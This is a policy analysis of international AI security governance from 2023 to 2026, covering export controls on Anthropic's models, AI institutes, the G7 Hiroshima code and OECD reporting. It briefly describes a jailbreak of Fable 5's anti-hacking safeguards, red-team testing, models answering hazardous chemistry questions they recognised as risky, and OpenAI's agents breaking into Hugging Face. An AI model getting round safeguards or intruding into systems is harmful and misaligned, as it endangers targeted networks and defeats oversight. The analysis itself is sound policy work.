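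Intelligence services and defence ministries want to protect secrets and keep an advantage over rivals. When a model finds an unknown flaw in popular software, they can tell the manufacturer, which protects everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. They also dislike limits on how they use a model. The American government put Anthropic on a supply chain blacklist after the company refused to allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Yet Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic spying, to use the company's Mythos model against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). An agency that uses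 a model for spying has little reason to let other countries study that model, or to let a summit text cover the agency's own activities.

AI institutes want to test models before release, if possible with the safeguards switched off, and to compare their methods with those of other institutes. They can help an agreement by producing evidence that several governments trust. But companies mostly give them access voluntarily and can withdraw it, so the institutes must be discreet about what they find.

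These bodies overlap. The National Cyber Security Centre belongs to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so the officials who would want to repair a flaw work for the same organisation as those who might want to exploit it. France put its AI institute under the secretariat that coordinates defence and national security for the prime minister.

### Guidance the agencies could agree on

In late November 2023, less than four weeks after the Bletchley summit, the British and American cyber agencies published guidelines for building AI systems securely. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed them, including Chile, Germany, Israel, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and South Korea. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation. Under them, developers should work out who might attack a system before building it, check the data and components they buy in, and protect the model's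 weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). They should release a system only after security testing, then monitor it and share what they learn from incidents. The agencies put the main responsibility on the companies that supply AI, since customers can rarely inspect it.

ANSSI published the second joint document on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. Canada's and India's agencies were among the co-signatories. The document describes three ways to attack an AI system: corrupting the data it learns from, extracting confidential data or the model itself, and feeding it inputs designed to fool it. It recommends that organisations using AI map their suppliers, track which other systems the AI can reach, limit its autonomy according to the damage it could do, and have a person approve critical actions.

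The agencies had an easier task than the leaders who met in Paris a few days later. Their advice is for engineers and managers, so no government had to promise anything. It does not address who should govern AI, and it deals with problems everyone wants to prevent, such as corrupted training data. The agencies also exchange warnings all year, and following the guidance does not require any of them to reveal what it can do to an opponent's network.

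China was not among the 18 countries in 2023, so the guidance is better evidence of trust among friendly agencies than of what rivals could agree on. We also can't tell from a list of endorsers whether developers took the advice. The UN's scientific panel concluded in 2026 that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nearly three years after the agencies had published their guidance.

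### From "safety" to "security" and "standards"

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the government refused to sign the Paris statement. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. He said the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The institute also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. It had mostly worked on severe risks already, so the change affected its stated purpose more than its testing. Campaigners who wanted governments to examine present harms, such as biased decisions, lost one body that might have done so.

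The American institute changed more. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but it also assesses foreign systems and is supposed to guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. That September it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. The findings may be right, but the centre's duty to promote American companies gives it a conflict of interest when it assesses their foreign competitors.

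The centre now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the centre. The answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tried the test on about 30 frontier models, which answered most of the questions even when they identified them as risky. Scale keeps the questions secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. This makes the results better evidence, but outsiders have to take them on trust.

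### The network and its joint tests

Ten countries and the EU agreed at Seoul in May 2024 to work towards a network of AI institutes, and its members first met in San Francisco that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The new name contains nothing the Trump administration had objected to, which probably made it easier for the American centre to stay.

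The network has run three joint testing exercises that mainly taught its members how to test:

- In the first, in 2024, several institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1. Small differences in method, such as how a tester worded a prompt, gave different results.
- The second compared two models in ten languages, and found that safeguards tended to hold up less well outside English.
- The third, in 2025, dealt with agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. Institutes tested whether agents would leak data or help with fraud, and how well they could carry out cyberattacks.

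These findings are useful because two governments cannot compare a model's danger if their tests give different results. They also contributed to the network's first guidance on best practice, which the AI Security Institute announced in July 2026 after a meeting in Seoul. But the first two exercises used models whose weights were already available to download, so no institute had to share anything secret. Although the network's members have shown they can test models together, they have not shown that one will give another a model that its own intelligence services want to keep.

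### Military uses have separate meetings

Binding AI agreements usually exclude defence explicitly. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves out national defence. A summit declaration creates no duties, so its drafters need not mention defence.

The Bletchley Declaration names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of concern but does not cover what armed forces or intelligence services may do with AI. At Seoul, ministers worried that a model might help "non-state actors" to obtain chemical or biological weapons. Mentioning only non-state actors is reasonable for these weapons, because treaties already forbid states to have them, but the ministers did not ask how states might use AI in cyberattacks. The New Delhi Declaration does not cover military use either.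 The UN General Assembly restricted its scientific panel and its Global Dialogue to the "non-military domain".

Under the Seoul commitments, companies should share with trusted actors, including their home governments, details that are too sensitive to publish. For most frontier developers, that means the US government. Neither this clause nor the Paris Call requires a home government to pass anything on, and the Paris Call commits only to publishing "non-sensitive" findings.

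Governments address military AI in separate agreements and meetings. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that 31 countries had joined an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI. During the Paris summit, a smaller group of countries signed a text on human control over weapons that use AI. A separate series of summits on military AI began in The Hague in 2023. At its meeting in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

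Separate meetings on military AI let a country cooperate on civilian AI without discussing its weapons. But civilian and military AI are not always different things. Banks can use Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems, and spies can use the same model to break into them. When a company sells such a model worldwide, a government that treats it as a weapon has to intervene in that company's business.

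### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5, which it gave only to selected organisations, is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted (Mondaq, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Fable's safeguards were meant to stop people using it for hacking. A researcher at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says this set off a "frenzied process" among officials.

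The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order did not bar Americans, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that Anthropic said it could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so the company disabled both models for all customers.

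In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that the demonstration found a few minor weaknesses that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It favoured letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor, while officials had reason to worry that even a narrow gap in a model available to hundreds of millions of people might help an attacker.

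The department eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to allow "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of trusted partners at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5 in the letter (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, the department lifted them, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

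| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected organisations |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Over 100 American companies and federal agencies |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | American organisations that the government had approved |

The last row shows that some previous users did not regain access to Mythos when the order ended. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Models* (2026) reported that foreign organisations still had to wait, and Chatham House reported that Anthropic was discussing their access with the government. Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release. An executive order on 2 June had asked companies to do this voluntarily for 30 days, a period reportedly reduced from 90 after lobbying.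 Ten days after that executive order, the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic showed what could happen to a company that officials did not trust.

OpenAI had a similar experience the same month. Sam Altman told his staff that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 "customer by customer" during a preview period. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, called this a de facto licensing regime and thought it was good that the government was acting at all, even without defined standards for when a model is safe to release.

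### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

Lutnick signed the order, and a US official confirmed that his department had sent it (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The department did not publish the order, so the legal site Just Security had to infer its basis from press reports. On 15 June, Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) called the authority "plausible" but the facts "murky". Bloomberg published the letter a day later.

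The letter turned out to be an "is informed" notice, with which the department can tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Lutnick cited two provisions. One is a rule about military intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The other is a clause in a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found several weaknesses in this:

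- The military intelligence rule covers certain countries, while the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve.
- Giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer and never sees its weights or code. The department itself said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.
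- The rules exempt software that is already widely available, which arguably included Fable.

The department's best reply is that if a rival can reproduce a model by training on enough of its answers, known as distillation, then giving the rival access starts to look like transferring the model. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The law review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The rule on exports to foreigners inside the United States excludes compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the original code from one.

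That makes the order's legal basis doubtful, particularly for people inside the United States. The Mondaq note calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later. The department secured compliance without first having to defend its reading of the law in court, so it has little reason not to try again.

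### Guarding a capability or sharing evidence about it

A government that wants to keep a dangerous capability from its rivals has to limit who can use the model, but it also has to let other governments test the model if it wants them to believe its claims about the danger. Both were possible before Fable's release. Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's institute and private testers had helped to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours, and that none of them found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of tasks. The order then excluded the British testers because they were foreign nationals, at a time when a second opinion on the flaw would have been most useful.

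The EU fared worse. It negotiated for weeks to get Mythos, then lost the offer within days. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. American defenders already had the tool by then.

Officials in Washington can defend getting access to AI models before allies do, because a model that finds flaws quickly is dangerous to everyone who has not yet repaired them, and each extra tester adds a risk of leaks. A few weeks' head start to secure American systems would do allies little harm, but the argument gets weaker as the delay grows, because allies run much of the same software. Chatham House adds that shutting out foreign institutes would not prepare the United States for a global crisis caused by AI, and would weaken the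 evidence and trust that governments would need in one.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objects more to how governments get early access to models than to the access itself. The American executive order lets officials preview models above a certain threshold, but because the threshold is classified, outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it fairly. The EU's AI Office can also demand information and run evaluations, but under published articles of the AI Act. Companies are reluctant to open their models to the office because it is a regulator. A secretive government partner may therefore get more access than an open one, which gives other governments a reason to be secretive too.

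RUSI also expects the restrictions to push other countries towards Chinese models that they can download and keep. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. If many countries do the same, the United States will have protected its best models but lost some influence, which its security agencies also value.

### Britain loses access and gets it back

In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting Britain's institute test it, reportedly the first time a major model had been released without the institute's testing. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked Anthropic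 and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from the British until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

An unnamed official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That claim is hard for outsiders to verify. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month, which fits the policy only if American officials had reviewed Astra first. On 25 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

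Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, called the first case a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute had more capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, a rule that the Americans go first means the institute with less capacity tests first. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, said that to Washington, a British-led network that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said that an institute which relies on volunteers "has no teeth". Both McBride's and Newton-Rex's points apply to any government whose safety policy depends on models it does not control.

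In October the White House reversed the request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. Asked about access to frontier AI systems, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

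Much of this history depends on leaks and unnamed officials. Bloomberg, not the government, published the June order. The main description of the jailbreak comes from the company whose product it affected. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, though they later welcomed its return. Parliament has also found the institute hard to reach. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained on 7 September that it had asked in July to meet the institute and waited almost two months for a reply, which proposed a date when committee members would be away.

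## How does the G7 process work, and whose aims does it serve?

G7 leaders discussed a scheme that might have given all their countries access to the best American models. Four months later, Britain regained its own testing access by lobbying the White House. The G7 had seemed a good place to arrange a shared scheme because its other members are all US allies. It also has its own AI agreement, the Hiroshima Process, which began before the Bletchley summit and has continued through a change of leader in five of the seven countries.

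### A club without staff or powers

B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), a Danish report, explains that the G7 has no formal powers and mainly coordinates its members' policies. It also has no permanent staff. The presidency passes to a different member each January, and that country runs the meetings and drafts the texts. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), Macron thanked his office, several French ministries and a secretariat for preparing the Evian summit. Japan held the presidency in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026. The United States takes over in 2027.

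Officials have practical reasons to prefer this arrangement to a summit with 60 or 90 delegations. They have fewer governments to persuade, and they already know their counterparts because G7 working groups meet throughout the year. Four of these groups deal with some part of AI security, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. One is for digital ministries, one for national cyber agencies, one for foreign ministries, and one for cyber experts from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors.

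China's absence also makes some conversations easier. Macron called "liberal democracies with developed economies" the DNA of the G7. Kirton (2026) makes the fullest case for working through the G7 in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*. He argues that all its leaders want to stop China from winning the AI race, that American networks are not safe unless allies' networks are too, and that technology companies would rather not meet eight different sets of rules. Kirton directs research on the G7 at the University of Toronto and has long viewed it favourably. Bitter (2026), another member of his group, points out in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the G7 cannot easily claim to speak for the world with a framework that does not include China.

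### The code of conduct

At their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, the G7 leaders told their ministers to begin talks on generative AI and finish them that year. *The Gender Code* (2025) lists the four parts of the result: an analysis of risks and opportunities, a set of guiding principles, a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and joint projects on tools and good practice. The leaders issued the principles and the code on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The code sets out eleven actions, which the principles state more briefly.

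The negotiators published no record of their bargaining, so the code itself is the main evidence of what each side wanted. A useful comparison is the eight voluntary commitments that leading American companies made to the White House in July 2023, described in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

| Action in the G7 code | Closest White House commitment |
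|---|---|
| 1. Test for risks and reduce them, before and during deployment | Internal and external red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) |
| 2. Find and fix vulnerabilities and misuse after deployment | Rewards for outsiders who report vulnerabilities |
| 3. Publish a system's capabilities, limits and suitable uses | Public reporting on the same subjects |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | Sharing information with governments and other companies |
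| 5. Adopt and disclose risk management policies | None |
| 6. Invest in physical security and cybersecurity | Protecting model weights |
| 7. Help users to recognise AI-generated content | Watermarks and other marks of origin |
| 8. Research societal and safety risks | Research on societal risks |
| 9. Build AI for problems such as climate and health | The same |
| 10. Support international technical standards | None of its own |
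| 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property | Only a general promise to advance privacy |

All eight American commitments have a counterpart in the code. The United States therefore got an international version of promises its companies had already made at home, without having to pass a law. The companies took on little that was new, and they would face fewer conflicting demands if other governments adopted the same list.

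The code appeared in the last weeks of negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Its three actions that go beyond the White House list deal with risk management policies, standards and data, which the Act also covers. Developers are supposed to follow the code while governments prepare more lasting rules, and each jurisdiction may apply it in its own way. The EU could treat the code as a stopgap until its law took effect, while Japan and the United States could treat it as enough.

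In November 2023, however, France, Germany and Italy, the three EU countries in the G7, proposed that the Act should leave the models behind systems such as ChatGPT to self-regulation through codes of conduct. A G7 code was a convenient example. The other negotiators did not accept the proposal, and the law they agreed on that December has binding duties for such models. So the code did not replace European regulation, although some of the governments that wrote it might have been content if it had.

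Japan probably wanted a framework that both Washington and Brussels could accept, with a Japanese name on it. Its later conduct fits this aim. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that, at the Paris meeting of November 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

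The G7 code lacks detail because it had to suit everyone. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) counted 12 transparency provisions in the code, compared with 30 in the EU's AI Act, 9 in a Canadian code and 5 in the American executive order of 2023. All 12 concern information for the public, whereas the Act also requires companies to inform governments and other firms. Under the code's fourth action, developers should share information on "dangerous, intended or unintended capabilities", but the code sets no deadline and no level of danger that triggers the duty. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it has no thresholds at which a company should stop.

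The code also had no signatories for over a year. Governments had written it for companies, but the companies preferred to cite their promises to their own governments. In December 2024, *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) noted that the companies that made the Seoul commitments had still not explicitly endorsed the code.

### Countries that joined later

Japan first sought support from governments. In May 2024 it launched the Hiroshima Process Friends Group for countries that agree with the spirit of the process. By August 2026, 69 countries and the EU had joined, according to 春夏冬. A parallel group for companies and international organisations had 52 members in October.

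Joining the Friends Group commits a government to very little. A member does not have to pass a law or make its companies report, and it had no part in writing the code. A small country may gain from joining, because it can adopt a ready-made set of expectations for foreign developers instead of drafting its own. Japan gains more. In October 2026 its internal affairs minister, Hisayuki Fujii, offered to use the group to spread the G7's values and to develop trustworthy AI with countries of the Global South, 春夏冬 reported.

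### The OECD's reporting scheme

Italy found a way to involve the companies. During its 2024 presidency, its officials asked the OECD to work out how to monitor voluntary use of the code, according to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD has a permanent staff, which the G7 lacks. It ran a pilot and opened the monitoring scheme on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

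Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a participating company must answer every question in a structured questionnaire based on the code's eleven actions. It must also attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every twelve months. The OECD publishes the answers in full and lists the company's name and logo. Its staff check that the company comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that every question is answered and that the links work, but they do not verify the answers themselves. The OECD may remove a company whose conduct does not match its report. Since nobody investigates that conduct, a removal would probably depend on a journalist or a former employee exposing the mismatch.

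Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names thirteen companies that promised at the start to report. Six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven were Japanese. None was European, perhaps because European firms were already preparing for a binding law. Nineteen organisations had published reports by April 2025, and the first round produced 25 in total, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

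The OECD launched a simpler version on 28 May 2026. It has separate questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or only use AI, and it also covers agents (OECD, 2026). More than 50 organisations promised to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Cohere, the Paris transport operator RATP, the clothes retailer Zalando and a preparatory school. Meta and xAI are not on that list and were not among the original thirteen. Anthropic is not on the 2026 list either, although it reported in the first round and may report again.

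On 2 October 2026 the OECD's site had reports from 31 organisations under the new version, so at least 20 of those that had promised one in May had not yet submitted it. The 31 were six more than the 25 in the full first round, which is a fairer comparison than the 19 of April 2025 that 春夏冬 uses. The increase came after the OECD had shortened the form and opened it to many more kinds of organisation. Seven of the 31 were Japanese, the same number as at the start.

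The OECD's analysts found in the first-round reports that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated evaluation methods, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). This finding is useful, but the analysts relied on what companies chose to write about themselves, and the OECD needs those companies to volunteer again.

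*Unmitigated?* (2026), which is more critical, found that 71 of the world's 100 largest companies publicly reported some measure against AI risks, but that they rarely connected a measure to a particular risk. The new OECD form does not solve this problem, because a company can complete it without naming any risk it faces. Reports that describe procedures in general terms are also hard to compare, although the OECD says the reports are comparable. *Unmitigated?* recommends that companies report against a fixed catalogue of controls, such as the 72 in an American government framework, and state which risk each control addresses.

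Wang and colleagues propose three tests for a voluntary commitment: it should be specific, suit the kind of company that makes it, and let the public verify it. The new form suits different kinds of company better than the old one because a retailer no longer answers questions meant for OpenAI. It does poorly on specificity and only partly allows public verification, since anyone can read the answers but outsiders cannot check most of them.

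### From Kananaskis to Evian

The leaders' next two summits treated AI very differently. At Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, they made 150 commitments. On AI, they gave priority to adoption by governments and businesses, especially small businesses, and to helping workers adjust (Goheen and van Nieuwstadt 2026, in *G7 France*). Bitter calculates that 47 per cent of the summit's commitments concerned digital matters, the highest share yet. When the G7's technology ministers met in Montréal that December, they still described their priorities as economic competitiveness and prosperity (G7 2025).

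The focus on helping small firms buy software suited Canada, which as host wanted the summit to succeed while Donald Trump attended. The United States had refused to sign the Paris statement four months earlier, but no member objects to helping small firms in this way. Canada also had its own companies to promote, including Cohere.

When the G7 leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June 2026, they had two new reasons to worry about frontier models. Anthropic's Mythos had shown how easily AI could find weaknesses in their networks, and the US Commerce Department had just cut off foreigners' access to it. But none of the nine statements the leaders adopted was about frontier AI. One was about protecting children online, which all seven governments were already working on.

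Frontier AI got one paragraph in the statement on economic growth, which the Prime Minister of Canada published. The leaders gave out these tasks:

- Finance ministers and central bank governors would "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI with supervisors, banks and technology companies, including its effects on productivity and jobs.
- The G7's cyber expert group would, "as appropriate", share more information and identify good practice.
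- Cybersecurity agencies and existing G7 groups would talk to each other more.

The leaders asked only for discussion of how frontier models affect financial stability, and they set no deadline and requested no report. News reports made this sound firmer. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* wrote that the leaders would have officials assess the effect. The text also gives little support to Bitter's view that Evian made up in substance for having a smaller share of digital commitments than Kananaskis.

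G7 leaders met business executives over lunch on the last day. Kirton writes that this was only the second time they had held a formal summit session with executives, after one with internet companies in 2011. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis came, and so did the heads of smaller companies from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and India. Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) quotes Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, who hoped to sell "sovereign AI" to every G7 country. The recent American order against Anthropic had strengthened his case.

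Altman told the G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", Japan Today reported. This was easy to say because the G7 cannot regulate anyone. He did not ask for a law in his own proposals that November.

### What became of the "trusted partners"

The allies' most urgent aim at Evian was to regain access to the American models. At the opening dinner on 15 June, several delegations discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, mainly with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary whose department had issued the order. The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* cited diplomatic sources as saying that the partners could be countries or companies, which would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences.

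Macron appealed to American self-interest, saying nobody would buy American AI if they feared Washington could switch it off. He expected progress within weeks. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said instead that countries needed to "build out and diversify". The two positions support each other, because a customer who is looking for another supplier has more bargaining power.

Progress came within weeks, but not through the G7. Washington lifted its general restrictions by the end of June, although the "trusted partners" it had approved for Mythos were all American. By September, "trusted partners" referred to an American programme that gives selected companies early access to models. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. In October the administration had still not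 published the programme's framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments as one of the unknowns.

There is no public sign that the G7 ever agreed on a scheme of its own. Britain and the EU each sought access separately. Washington had good reason to prefer separate arrangements, because they let it decide each case and withdraw access from one ally without offending the rest. A common scheme would have given the other six governments a shared claim on American models.

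### Seven members, one refusal

Macron left Evian with a second project, a platform where democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share information about security. His digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, pursued it at ministerial meetings in September and October, seeking a high-level G7 group that would test advanced models and exchange reports of risks and incidents. On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised a similar idea with his G7 colleagues, a "technology stability board" modelled on the board that monitors the global financial system, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

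After the online meeting of 20 October, Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reported that the ministers had agreed to work together more closely. However, France had published only a chair's statement, which a host can issue without the others' approval. The statement lists loss of control as one of the risks and a high-level group as one option members could consider. It also recommends using existing work, such as the Hiroshima reports and the network of AI institutes.

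Le Hénanff later told the French Senate that the United States would not join the other six in a statement and had asked them to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety*. An unnamed White House official called the French plan vague and worried about needless bureaucracy. The complaint about vagueness has some merit, since the published statement does not settle who would run the group or what it could require. But the other members could have fixed that in negotiation if Washington had wanted a group at all.

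Her account may also make the other six sound more united than they were. France took its ideas outside the G7 and launched the Paris Call on 9 November. Canada, Britain and Japan had joined by the next day, but Germany and Italy were not listed. Marco Rubio was in Paris at the same time for a meeting of G7 foreign ministers, where he promised to promote an innovation agenda for "superintelligence", according to *Рубио привёз на G7 повестку Трампа* (2026).

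### Does a small club make better promises?

The G7's small membership clearly helped it move quickly. It went from a leaders' decision to an eleven-point code in about five months, and the code was still in use three years later. But the negotiators had a head start, because the White House had already got American companies to agree to most of the contents. They also avoided the hardest question, whether the rules should be binding, by letting each jurisdiction decide for itself.

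The G7's small membership has not made its promises on AI more precise than those of larger gatherings. The Seoul commitments came from a larger and more varied group, including a Chinese company, yet nothing in the G7 code is as demanding. They commit companies to set risk thresholds and, in extreme cases, to stop developing or deploying a model. The New Delhi Declaration, with 88 endorsers, is vaguer than either, so the size of a group does not determine how precise its promises are. By Kirton's count, G7 members keep most of their promises on AI, though some, such as a promise to "further discuss" something, are easy to keep.

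The reporting procedure is the most exact part of the Hiroshima Process, with a yearly deadline and full publication. This is due more to the OECD's staff than to the number of governments that asked for the procedure. A larger forum could hire similar staff, but the organisers of the AI summits have so far chosen not to.

The G7's small size also gives its strongest member a lot of power. At a summit with 60 governments, the others can publish a statement without the United States, as they did in Paris in 2025. A G7 text without the United States would have left out the country whose companies build most of the models, and the other six did not issue one. France plans to raise the high-level group again in December, its last month as president. If France fails, the United States will decide whether to continue. Britain intends to put AI high on the agenda of the G20, which it will chair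 in 2027.

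## How do these aims change the text of an agreement?

When the United States declined to join the other six G7 members in a statement on frontier AI, French officials could either weaken the draft until Washington accepted it or take their project elsewhere, and they chose to take it elsewhere. The political scientist Robert Putnam explained in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) why negotiators often face this choice.

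Putnam compared negotiation to a game at two tables. At the international table, a negotiator bargains with other governments. At the domestic table, the same negotiator deals with the people whose support an agreement needs at home, such as ministers, legislators, business groups and voters. Putnam used the term "win-set" for the range of agreements those people would accept. Two governments can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

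Putnam's idea applies to summit declarations even though nobody votes on them, because he included informal approval as well as votes. A president who signs a text that his party and its donors hate will suffer politically even if no legislature ever sees it. Company heads also have a domestic table of investors, directors and staff.

Putnam's main case was the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise. In each government, a faction already wanted the policy that other countries were demanding, and foreign pressure helped that faction win at home. A summit can therefore change what governments do, but only if a faction inside each government already wants the change.

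### How far can a text go?

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we rate a text's strictness from 0 (no obligations) to 10 (binding limits with penalties). The host's supporters will accept 3 to 9, since a weaker text would embarrass them. A reluctant great power will accept 0 to 4. The companies will accept 2 to 6, because they want some rules for their rivals but not too many for themselves.

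| Who has to agree | Texts they can all accept |
|---|---|
| Host, great power and companies | 3–4 |
| Host and great power | 3–4 |
| Host and companies | 3–6 |
| Great power and companies | 2–4 |

The host, the companies and the great power can all agree only on a text between 3 and 4. Leaving out the companies would not help the host, because the great power's upper limit is lower than theirs. If the host leaves out the great power, the text can reach 6, but it no longer covers the state where most laboratories are.

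Whether that is worth it depends on how much of the industry the stricter text would cover. A rough measure is strictness multiplied by the share of frontier development covered. A text at 4 that covers everything scores 4, so a text at 6 must cover more than two thirds of frontier development to do better. If three quarters of frontier development takes place in the great power, and that country's companies stay out as well, the stricter text scores only 1.5. But the companies can sign without their government. If those responsible for half of all frontier development did so, coverage would rise to three quarters and the score to 4.5. That score is generous, because a company's signature has no state backing and is worth less than a government's.

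A small win-set can help a negotiator. If the great power convinces the others that its supporters would reject anything above 3, the only text they can all agree on is 3, whether or not the claim is true. But if it claims a limit of 2, it gets no agreement with the host, which may suit a government that never wanted one.

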